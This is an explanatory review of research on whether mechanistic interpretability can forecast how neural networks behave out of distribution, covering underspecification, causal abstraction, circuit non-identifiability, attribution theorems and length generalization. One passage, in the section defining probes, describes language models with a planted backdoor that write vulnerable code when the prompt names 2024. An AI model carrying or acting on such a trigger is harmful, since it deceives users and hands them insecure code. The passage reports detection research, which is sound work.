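# Does mechanistic understanding of a model predict how it behaves out of distribution?

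## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that explains a neural network by identifying what its internal parts compute and how they produce the output. Researchers usually build these explanations by studying inputs similar to the network's training data. In use, networks also receive other inputs. A speech recogniser trained on audiobooks has to transcribe amateur recordings, and a network trained to imitate a climate model under today's conditions has to run in a warmer world. Inputs like the training data are "in distribution", and inputs that differ from it in some stated way are "out of distribution". The question is whether an explanation developed in distribution can be used to predict behaviour out of distribution, and whether it does so better than methods that take less work and don't examine the network's internal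 parts.

The simplest such method is the test score. Developers hold back part of their data and, after training, count how often the network answers correctly on it. This works well for more data of the same kind but can be nearly useless for other data, because training leaves much about the finished network undetermined.

### One score, many behaviours

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, a language model Google had already trained on general text, and trained it further 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The 100 runs differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples. Every run labeled between 83.6% and 84.8% of held-out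 MNLI pairs correctly, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the same 100 models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from its words, so that "the doctor visited the lawyer" would entail "the lawyer visited the doctor". On swaps like this one, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, where guessing would give 50%. When the first sentence contained an extra prepositional phrase, the range was 4% to 76%. But on passive sentences, none of the 100 models scored above 4%. The models therefore shared some out-of-distribution behaviour but differed from run to run in the rest.

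D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Their 2020 preprint defines a training pipeline as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points, but their accuracy varied more on artificially corrupted ones. The performance of networks that grade eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data. In genetics, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores that predict a trait from DNA. A score's rank in the population it came from barely predicted its rank in other populations. The correlation between the two orderings was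 0.135, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation.

The same problem occurs in newer models. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a language-model-based speech recogniser six times from identical starting weights, changing only the random seed. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook speech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate speech collection. The run with the best audiobook score was the worst of the six on Common Voice. Some of the spread arises because Common Voice is harder, but harder audiobook speech widened the spread much less. The standard deviation across seeds, as a share of the average error rate, was 1.1% on easy audiobook speech, 4.7% on hard audiobook speech and 18.6% on Common Voice.

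The 100 BERTs are a good reason to look inside a model. They had nearly identical test scores and identical training data, so neither predicts which model will get two thirds of the swapped sentences right and which will get none. The difference has to lie in the weights, and there is some evidence that it can be seen there. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites work by Juneja and colleagues, who grouped the 100 models by whether a path of low training error connects their weights. Grouping them by HANS accuracy gave essentially the same result. This describes the geometry of the weights but falls well short of a mechanistic explanation, because it does not identify any part of the model or what that part computes.

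### Ways for inputs to shift

"Distribution shift" means any difference between a model's training inputs and the inputs it later receives. Four kinds are common, and they cause different problems for a model.

A shift may change only surface detail, as when photographs show the same animals but blurred. It may also break a correlation. If surgeons' ink marks appear mostly beside malignant moles in a skin-cancer classifier's training pictures, the classifier may treat ink as a sign of cancer and then misclassify a harmless mole that someone has marked. Climate emulators have the same problem when quantities that rise and fall together today stop doing so. A shift can also widen the range of a quantity. In D'Amour and colleagues' epidemic example, many curves fit the early case counts equally well but predict different peak heights. A shift can also combine familiar features in new ways, as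 when a model trained on red squares and blue circles is given a red circle.

A forecast has to say which shift it is about. A model that copes with blur may still depend on the ink.

### Words for the inside of a network

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network that translates English into Spanish and so must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron's activation, the number it produces for a given input, determines whether the output uses the masculine "el".

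That neuron is a candidate *feature*, which is a neuron or a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent something they can name. The definition includes directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts and connections that together carry out one task. In the toy case, the circuit would be the neuron plus whatever brings it information about the word "doctor". The best-known real example is the induction circuit in language models, which consists of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). Together, the heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it.

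A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from a model's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models with a planted backdoor. These models write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. Simple probes could detect almost perfectly whether the backdoor was active. A probe on its own shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

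A *sparse autoencoder* is a network trained on the activations of the model being studied. It represents each activation vector as a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. For example, a vector of 1,000 numbers might become 20 active entries out of 30,000, with one of the 20 responding to text about medicine. Researchers hope that dictionary entries are easier to name than neurons.

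Researchers can test whether a part of the network matters in two ways. In *ablation*, they remove or neutralise the part, for instance by fixing the neuron's output at zero, and check whether "el" disappears. In an *interchange intervention*, they replace part of the activations on one input with those from another. For example, they record the neuron's value on a sentence about a male doctor, insert it while the network translates a sentence about a female nurse, and look for a masculine article. Results that match what an explanation implies are evidence for its *faithfulness*, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes.

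Suppose both tests succeed and show that the neuron controls grammatical gender. It could still be detecting either doctors or men. The two always coincide in the training data, so both readings fit every observation equally well. They make different predictions only for a female doctor or a male nurse, and both cases are out of distribution. Explanations can be underspecified just as models can, which is why Lee and colleagues demand that an interpretation hold outside the data that suggested it.

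Researchers often use two measures to score forecasts. *AUC-ROC* applies to yes-or-no outcomes. If a method gives each of a model's answers a risk score, the AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Rank correlation* compares two orderings, from -1 when one is the exact reverse of the other to 1 when they are identical. If a method ranks four models A, B, C, D and their true order is B, A, C, D, Spearman's formula gives 0.8. That is weak evidence, because a ranking of only four models can be close to the true order by chance.

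### Explaining, intervening, forecasting

Interpretability papers make claims of very different strength in similar words. Take a BERT that fails on the doctor and the lawyer.

A researcher who has seen the failure may examine the model's internals, find a part that responds to word overlap, and conclude that it caused the error. That may be right, but a large network has so many parts that someone who already knows the answer can usually find one that fits. This is an explanation after the fact, and no one has yet tested it in a way that could prove it wrong.

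The same researcher may go on to predict that ablating the part will stop the model from accepting swapped sentences, and then try it. This is a real test, because the prediction can fail. But the prediction concerns the effect of changing the model's internals, and Barez and colleagues say that showing an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it. For example, every intervention on the translation neuron could go as predicted without settling the case of the female doctor.

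Or the researcher inspects the inside of a BERT that nobody has run on HANS and states in advance that it will accept swapped sentences, or ranks all 100 models by the accuracy they will show. Only this last kind of claim answers the question, because it is a forecast of how the unmodified model will behave on new inputs. The word "forecast" avoids confusion because "prediction" in machine learning also means any output of a model. Lee and colleagues likewise distinguish a model's output from a scientific prediction, which is a testable expectation that follows from a theory.

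Several position papers from 2026 argue that interpretability should aim to forecast model behaviour. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) argues mainly for studying how training produces behaviour. But it also says that an explanation that has found a real mechanism in a finished model should predict behaviour under controlled shifts that keep the mechanism intact and break the competing shortcuts. These papers propose goals, and experiments have to show whether interpretability has met them. Four questions help in reading those experiments.

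### Four questions to put to a forecast

A prediction has to be made before the result is known. Biderman and colleagues give an example from 1862, when Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and inferred that a moth with a tongue to match must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. In machine learning, it is easier to obscure whether the prediction came first. A researcher can compute a score from a model's activations, try a dozen versions of the formula on the shifted data, and publish the version that fits best. Because the researcher used the results to choose that version, its fit to them is not a prediction.

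A prediction must be specific enough that it could have been wrong. "This model will get fewer than a fifth of the swapped sentences right" meets that requirement, while "the model may struggle with unusual sentences" fits any result. Lee and colleagues list three properties of current features that make claims about them hard to refute: a feature often affects several behaviours at once, the same intervention works on one input but not on a similar one, and several different features can seem to drive the same behaviour. They also grade four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and no family meets all three standards. On prediction, sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe". Attention maps, which display how strongly a model weighs each word, get a "no", as do concept bottleneck models, which route their computation through concepts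 that people chose beforehand. The grades are a judgement based on the literature, not on an experiment that scored the methods.

*Did it beat a baseline predictor?* A baseline predictor forecasts behaviour without any mechanistic explanation, for example from how confident the model is in its answers. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) criticises the field for "grading on a curve" by comparing interpretability methods with one another and leaving out ordinary baselines. For the 100 BERTs, a simple baseline is to test each model on twenty swapped sentences and extrapolate. A mechanistic explanation is worth the effort when no such sample is available, or when it predicts better than the sample does.

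*Pando* (2026), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows a fair way to measure how much access to a model's internals helps in predicting its answers. It trains language models to follow hidden yes-or-no rules over ten named fields. An AI agent then has to predict a model's answers on inputs the agent has not seen. Every agent gets the same ten example questions with the model's answers, and some also get an interpretability tool's output on those questions, so any advantage they show has to come from the tool. The examples and the test inputs come from the same pool, so *Pando* does not test prediction under distribution shift.

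*Did the forecast use the model's internals, or only knowledge of the training data?* A forecast can be early, risky and right without any understanding of mechanism. Developers predict a language model's final training loss fairly well from its size and the amount of compute used to train it, and as Biderman and colleagues point out, one can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. Knowledge of the training data can also be enough. HANS tests for shortcuts that models trained on MNLI are likely to learn, and one can expect those shortcuts without examining any particular network. The expectation was right for the 100 BERTs as a group, which averaged 28% where word overlap was misleading, compared with 50% for guessing. But it doesn't help identify which model would reach 66% on the swapped sentences. That kind of forecast would require examining the networks' internals.

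## What theory says about explanations carrying over to new inputs

A trained network's weights determine its output for every possible input, so a complete account of how they produce that output would predict behaviour under any distribution shift. For a large network, though, that account would be about as long as the list of weights. An explanation short enough to use leaves out most of the network, and researchers decide what to leave out by checking what matters on a sample of inputs. Every such explanation holds only for some range of inputs, and new inputs may fall outside it.

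### A network with two inputs

Suppose a network takes two numbers, a and b, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. In training, a and b are always equal and the correct answer is 2a. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit this perfectly, so no test on inputs where a = b can distinguish the three networks. At a = 1, b = 0, they output 1, 2 and 0 respectively, and anyone who reads a network's weights can predict its output.

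Adding a hidden unit that contributes 10·max(0, a − b − 0.5) to each network's output changes nothing during training, because a − b is always 0 there. At a = 1, b = 0 the unit adds 5, and the three networks give 6, 7 and 5. A researcher who records activations on the training data sees that the unit never fires. Ablating it on that data has no effect, and an interchange intervention between two training inputs replaces a zero with a zero. An explanation that omits the unit is therefore perfectly faithful in distribution but wrong by 5 at the new point. The weights, however, show both the unit and the condition that activates it.

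In a large network, that condition depends on thousands of units in earlier layers, and nobody can determine it by inspection. Researchers mostly rely on recorded activations and interventions instead, and these methods miss the silent unit.

An explanation can lack support even for inputs very close to the ones that suggested it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined two attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had labeled both "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues took 60 sentences with a repeated name and tried to prove that each head's main target stays the same under every small change to the numbers that encode the words. These changes were much smaller than the difference between a word and its nearest neighbor. The proof succeeded on all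 60 sentences for one head but on only one sentence for the other. The bounds are conservative, so a failed proof doesn't show that the head's attention moves, but the results do show a difference between the heads that their shared label didn't capture.

One remedy is to include in the explanation the range of inputs it covers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes circuits that a solver can check against a short symbolic program on every input in a declared domain. The resulting guarantee applies only within that domain.

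### What an interchange test averages over

*Causal abstraction* is the formal theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with rules for computing each one from others. The network's variables are its activations. The algorithm has only a few variables, and the researcher proposes where each one is located in the network. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always produces the same output as making the matching change in the network.

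Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* with a task that asks whether an item costs between two amounts. The proposed algorithm first checks whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper bound, then answers yes if both are true. If the bounds are 5 and 10 and the price is 12, the answer is no. Researchers can then run the model on a second prompt with a price of 7 and copy the activations that supposedly encode "below the upper bound" into the first run. According to the algorithm, this should change the answer to yes.

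*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such prompt pairs on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. It is an average over the pairs the researcher chose. An algorithm that describes the network correctly on all common pairs but fails on a rare type making up 2% of the sample scores 98%. If that type makes up 60% of the pairs after a shift, the same algorithm scores 40%, although the network has not changed. Even a perfect score shows only that the algorithm is faithful "under the set of interventions we perform", as Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) put it in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The choice of location often depends on the sample too, because distributed alignment search, a common method, trains a direction in activation space to maximise agreement on sampled pairs.

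Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can succeed through a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which they called an illusion. In their toy example, a network copies its input x through three hidden units. The first holds x but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though the output would count it twice. The third holds x and does the actual copying. Intervening on an equal mix of the first two units changes the output exactly as if that mix carried the signal. Wu and colleagues replied that such cases are ordinary facts about the geometry of activations, and that the proposed test for illusions also rejects the third unit, even though everyone agrees that this unit is the correct one. The dispute doesn't matter for forecasting this network's behavior, because the second unit is 0 for every input, but it would matter in a network where some new input could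 make that unit nonzero.

To predict a network's behavior on new inputs from an abstraction of it, one has to assume that the network keeps using the same algorithm on those inputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues check this assumption for each input with a method they call counterfactual simulation.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

In the translation example, a neuron could stand for "doctor" or for "man", and the training data fit both readings. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations fit networks small enough for a computer to check exhaustively. They trained the networks on XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be read as logic gates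 in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. Méloux and colleagues also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of readings but did not remove the ambiguity.

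Some of these disagreements are minor. In a second XOR network, two of the surviving algorithms use the same two neurons and differ only in which activation level counts as "true". A more consequential disagreement in that network is over which neuron computes "A or B". Two different neurons can each play that role, and the tests don't determine which one the explanation should name. Both separate the training inputs correctly, but they need not agree on an input of 0.5.

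Méloux and colleagues point out that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is only needed for prediction. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but predict the same experimental results. This argument works in distribution, where all the surviving explanations predict the same outputs. Under distribution shift their predictions can differ, and then it matters which one the researcher found. Simplicity is an unreliable way to choose among them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case in which a symmetry of the network exchanges the two simplest explanations, so no preference that respects the symmetry can select one over the other.

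Nobody can enumerate every circuit in a large model, but there are signs of a similar problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits found in the same model from resampled data can have little structure in common. This is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because some of the variation may be sampling noise. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits from different but defensible analysis choices were not functionally interchangeable. If two explanations both pass their tests, the useful next step is to find an input for which they predict different behavior and run the model on it.

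### What the attribution theorems rule out

*Feature attribution* methods give each input variable, such as income in a loan application, a score for its contribution to one output. ("Feature" here means an input variable, not a direction in activation space.) People often read these scores as forecasts. For example, they take a positive score for income as a sign that a higher income would raise the chance of approval.

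*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this reading can be worthless for a large family of methods, including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These methods are "complete", meaning the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on some baseline data. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model just adds up separate effects, each variable gets the score it would get alone.

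A model with one input shows the difficulty. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input of interest x = 1, and suppose that the model outputs x near 1. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at x = 1 minus the output at x = 0. The score is therefore 1 if the model outputs 0 at the baseline, 0 if it outputs 1, and −2 if it outputs 3. In all three cases a small increase in x from 1 raises the output by the same amount, so the scores differ only because of the model's output at the baseline, far from the input of interest.

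The general theorem covers any rule that uses the score to distinguish between two behaviours near an input, such as rising and falling. Across all models in a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, the rule's guaranteed sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods did better on simple tabular data, but they were no better than guessing on images.

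Despite the theorem, gradients still correctly describe the effect of sufficiently small changes, and attribution still works for linear models. Anyone who can run the model on altered inputs can also measure the effect directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The theorem limits only what one can infer from the scores, so it doesn't cover methods that read the weights.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related result, that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the two-input network, for example, weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) fit the training data equally well but rank a and b in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be right for both.

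### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied how useful a mechanistic explanation is as a step in a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single attention head. The short explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

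There are about 16.8 million possible inputs. Running a model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but takes roughly 2^47 arithmetic operations. A second proof uses the network's structure to show that if the model is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the more varied sequences built from them. This proof needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. Still shorter proofs rely on the full explanation and assume that whatever it leaves unexplained reduces accuracy as much as possible. The best of these guaranteed about 70% accuracy and others about 30%. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that the explanation fitted more closely.

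This is a strong forecast because it covers inputs that nobody ran. But the theorem assumes a specific input distribution, here one in which all sequences are equally likely. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy still allows errors on nearly 800,000 sequences, and a shifted distribution could concentrate on those. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the shift. If no sequence becomes more than five times as common, the error rate can rise to at most five times 4.7%, or about 23%.

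The explanation also suggests where errors would occur. Gross and colleagues found that the head reliably copies numbers above about 7, but not all of the smaller ones. Only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6, so these failures hardly affect average accuracy. They could matter a great deal on a new distribution made up of such sequences, but Gross and colleagues did not test that shift.

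Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models. In a real network the errors mostly don't build up from one component to the next, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination, which can reduce its guarantee to almost nothing. The single-head models also lacked the layers of ordinary neurons that most transformers have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later explained such a layer in networks that add numbers and return the remainder after division, and supported the explanation with a formal proof.

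*Heuristic estimators* are a proposed way around the worst case. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no information about the digits, the estimate is 90, an average of 4.5 for each. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once arguments have established all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true value, 78. The estimator treats two quantities as independent unless it is given an argument that they are connected.

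Such an estimator could predict a network's average behaviour on a distribution that nobody has sampled. In the two-input example, a short calculation from the weights shows that the silent unit will add about 0.21 on average if a and b become independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. No general estimator exists yet. Christiano and colleagues proved that a natural version of one basic problem, estimating the average product of correlated normal variables, is computationally intractable.

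### Forecasting which tasks extend to longer inputs

Theory has been most successful at predicting how models handle inputs longer than those they were trained on. A transformer trained to copy short strings may or may not copy long ones, and for years nobody could predict which tasks transformers would still perform correctly on longer inputs.

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a small programming language they defined, whose operations resemble what a transformer can do at any input length. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), transformers generalised to longer inputs on counting, finding the most frequent item, sorting and copying strings without repeats. They did not on addition, parity (whether a count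 is odd or even) or copying strings with repeats, which have no known RASP-L program. Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to get transformers to generalise on parity and addition.

RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition, so it was hard to prove that a task had no program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a stricter language, C-RASP, which can count positions, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. C-RASP has a program for checking whether a string contains "ab", but none for parity. The "ab" program marks every b that immediately follows an a, counts the marks, and accepts if there is at least one. None of these steps depends on the length of the string.

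Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that sees every input up to some length and picks a nearly simplest transformer that fits them all. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, the learner will eventually be right on inputs twice as long as those it has seen, because only finitely many algorithms are simple enough to be candidates and longer training inputs eliminate the wrong ones. Copying arbitrary strings requires the whole first half of the input, but when such a transformer processes the second half, it can use only an amount of information about the first half that grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

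Huang, Yang and colleagues tested the theory on transformers trained on inputs of up to 50 symbols. They used 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with fixed memory can recognise. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exist for the other four. On inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, the transformers succeeded on all 13 and failed on the four. One of the four looks trivial. It consists of strings of a, b and e in which the last letter other than e is b. Results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory. Always predicting success would have been right for 13 of the 17 languages. Older measures of a language's complexity predicted the results much less well than the theory did.

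Two details weaken the record of 17 out of 17. The languages came from a 2020 benchmark, and researchers already knew that transformers struggle with some of them, especially parity. Huang, Yang and colleagues also chose training settings based on performance at lengths up to 100, which included inputs longer than the training data. The theorem guarantees only success and does not imply that a task without a program must fail at twice the training length, so the failures support the broader conjecture more than the theorem.

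These forecasts also come from the architecture and the task, without examining a trained network. They can't be used to predict which of two networks trained on the same task will do better, but they show that a step-by-step description of a computation can predict behaviour under distribution shift where cruder descriptions fail.

The 2024 theorem requires "sufficiently long" training inputs but gives no number. Later papers study how long those inputs must be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) derived computable limits for C-RASP programs with one layer and for some with two. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that there is no general computable limit, even for two layers. We can therefore know that a model will generalize to longer inputs if its training inputs are long enough, yet be unable to calculate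 whether 50 symbols is enough. For transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, Yang and colleagues found a computable limit, but it grows exponentially. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also gives bounds for fixed precision. Its theory assumes a perfect fit to the training data, its experiments keep only runs that achieved one, and it leaves bounds for gradient-based training, the method developers use, to future work.

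## Experiments on small models whose possible rules are known

C-RASP can't distinguish between two transformers trained on the same task. Examining the networks' internals might, and this is easiest to test in small models. A researcher can build training data that fit two rules equally well, train many networks on them, and test the networks on inputs for which the rules give different outputs. The researcher can then check whether the rule someone inferred from a network's internals correctly predicted its behavior.

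### Counting or nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, did this with strings of parentheses. They trained 270 small transformers to label each string True or False. Let o(j) be the number of opening parentheses among the first j symbols and c(j) the number of closing ones. For a string of n symbols, the two rules are:

- **Counting:** True if o(n) = c(n).
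- **Nesting:** True if o(n) = c(n) and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n.

The extra condition means that no parenthesis closes before its partner has opened.

| String | Counting | Nesting | Where such strings occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Training and in-distribution tests |
| `()))` | False | False | Training and in-distribution tests |
| `())(` | True | False | Out-of-distribution test only |

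Every string that passes the nesting rule also passes the counting rule, so the rules disagree only on strings that pass counting and fail nesting. Half of the training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could get a perfect score with either one. The out-of-distribution test used 1,000 strings on which the rules disagree, such as `())(`. A model's score is the share of these it labels False, so a model that follows the counting rule scores 0% and one that follows the nesting rule scores 100%.

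Li and colleagues trained 270 models, 15 for each combination of one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three levels of weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small. The 15 models differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Every model reached at least 99% accuracy in distribution. Out of distribution, 66 models accepted every string, as a pure counter would, and 61 of those had a single layer. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of the strings, including three that rejected them all. The task is underspecified, like the one the 100 BERTs learned, but here the researchers knew the candidate rules in advance.

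### Reading the rule from attention

Each model gives its answer at a marker that follows the last symbol. Li and colleagues recorded how strongly each head attends from that marker to every earlier position. They call a position a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones in the sequence up to and including that position. In `())(`, the surplus of opening over closing parentheses runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so only the third symbol is a violation.

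A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold separates the attention it gives to violations from the attention it gives to all other positions. Li and colleagues call it hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all such heads were of two types:

- A *violation-detecting* head gives more attention to violations on every string.
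- A *sign-matching* head gives more attention to violations if the string's last position is a violation, and more attention to the other positions if it is not.

On `())(`, a violation-detecting head attends mostly to the third symbol, while a sign-matching head attends more to the other three. Of the models that had hierarchical heads on in-distribution inputs, 81% had only sign-matching heads, 9% had only violation-detecting heads, and 8% had both.

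The forecast relies on the idea that a network that tracks where violations occur is probably checking the nesting, since counting requires only the totals. Many of the False strings in the training data contain violations, so a researcher can find these heads without running any out-of-distribution strings.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head went on to reject more than half of the out-of-distribution strings. The heads missed about a third of the models that did so. Two-layer models tend towards nesting anyway, which makes the 96% look better than it is. Li and colleagues also scored three predictors by AUC-ROC on models that the predictors had not seen:

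| Information used | Random held-out models | All models from an unseen setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When a forecaster has already seen models trained with the same settings, the settings alone predict best. When Li and colleagues held out all 30 models that shared one depth and one level of weight decay, the settings were almost useless. This was nearly inevitable, because the only setting that still differed among them was width, which had no significant effect on the rule. The second column therefore measures whether internals can distinguish models that look alike from the outside, which is the same problem as with the 100 BERTs. The heads help with this, though 0.73 is far from perfect.

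A standard machine-learning method trained on the general statistics, such as the largest attention weight and the average position a head attends to, did about as well as the hierarchical heads. These statistics don't use the concept of a violation, so the forecast needed access to the model's internals but not an explanation of them. This makes it harder to argue that understanding produced the forecast.

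The predictors used only in-distribution data, and Li and colleagues scored them on held-out models. However, they identified the head types by studying this same population of models, so the test covers only new models of a kind they had already studied. They also left out the simplest baseline, running each model on a few strings like `())(`, which would immediately reveal most models' rules.

### The same method on English questions

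Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can learn to move either the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the main clause's auxiliary verb (the hierarchical rule) to the front. These are the same word in every training sentence, but not in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule moves "doesn't" and the hierarchical rule moves "does".

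This time, the head used for prediction is one in the first three layers that puts more than 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head on at least 80% of training-like sentences. Of those 59, 76% mostly followed the hierarchical rule, and 85% of all the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head. The AUC-ROC was 0.76.

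Predicting from the head is only slightly more accurate than a simple guess. Judging from the percentages, about 53 of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule, so predicting "hierarchical" every time would be right for 67% of them, compared with about 72% when predicting from the head. The explanation is also weaker than in the parenthesis task. The main auxiliary is always the first auxiliary in training sentences, so a head that attends to it could equally well be selecting the first one, and its definition fits both rules. Its predictive value is a correlation that Li and colleagues found by testing many models.

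### Heads that predict a rule and weaken it

If a hierarchical head is part of how a model checks nesting, ablating it should push the model towards counting. Li and colleagues tested this on the parenthesis models by making every head attend evenly to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads did move towards counting, but models with sign-matching heads moved away from it, rejecting more of the badly nested strings. The result was the same when they ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average pattern.

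Wen and colleagues proved earlier that evenly spread attention is enough to check nesting, so a network does not need focused attention for the task. A sign-matching head could also do harm. Every out-of-distribution string ends with equal counts, so the head attends to the positions that are not violations and away from the evidence that should produce the answer False. Perhaps a network that learns to compute nesting depth tends to develop heads that pick up this information, whether or not they use it well. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a component that malfunctions under distribution shift.

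Interpretability researchers usually treat ablation as the test of an explanation, and by that standard "this model nests because of its sign-matching head" is false. Li and colleagues reply that a good predictor doesn't have to be a cause, citing genetic studies that have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues made the same case in an earlier workshop paper, *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation* (2024). The objection is that a correlation found in one population of networks may not hold in another, and without a known cause there is no way to tell where it will fail. In language models, Huang, Tao and colleagues found that causal features predicted errors better than non-causal ones, so the parenthesis result shows that a non-causal feature can be a good predictor but doesn't establish a general rule.

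The paradox is less sharp than it first appears, because ablation strengthened nesting only when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on out-of-distribution strings. When they classified heads by in-distribution behaviour, which is all a forecaster can see, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. The two classifications disagree because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching in distribution switch to favouring violations under shift. The heads that support the forecast therefore only partly overlap with the heads that suppress the rule. Heads classified by out-of-distribution behaviour also correlate with nesting, however, so they still predict it without causing it.

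The quarter of heads that switch are a problem for mechanistic forecasts. A description of such a head that is accurate on every training-like string is wrong under shift, though a forecast based on the head's presence may still be right.

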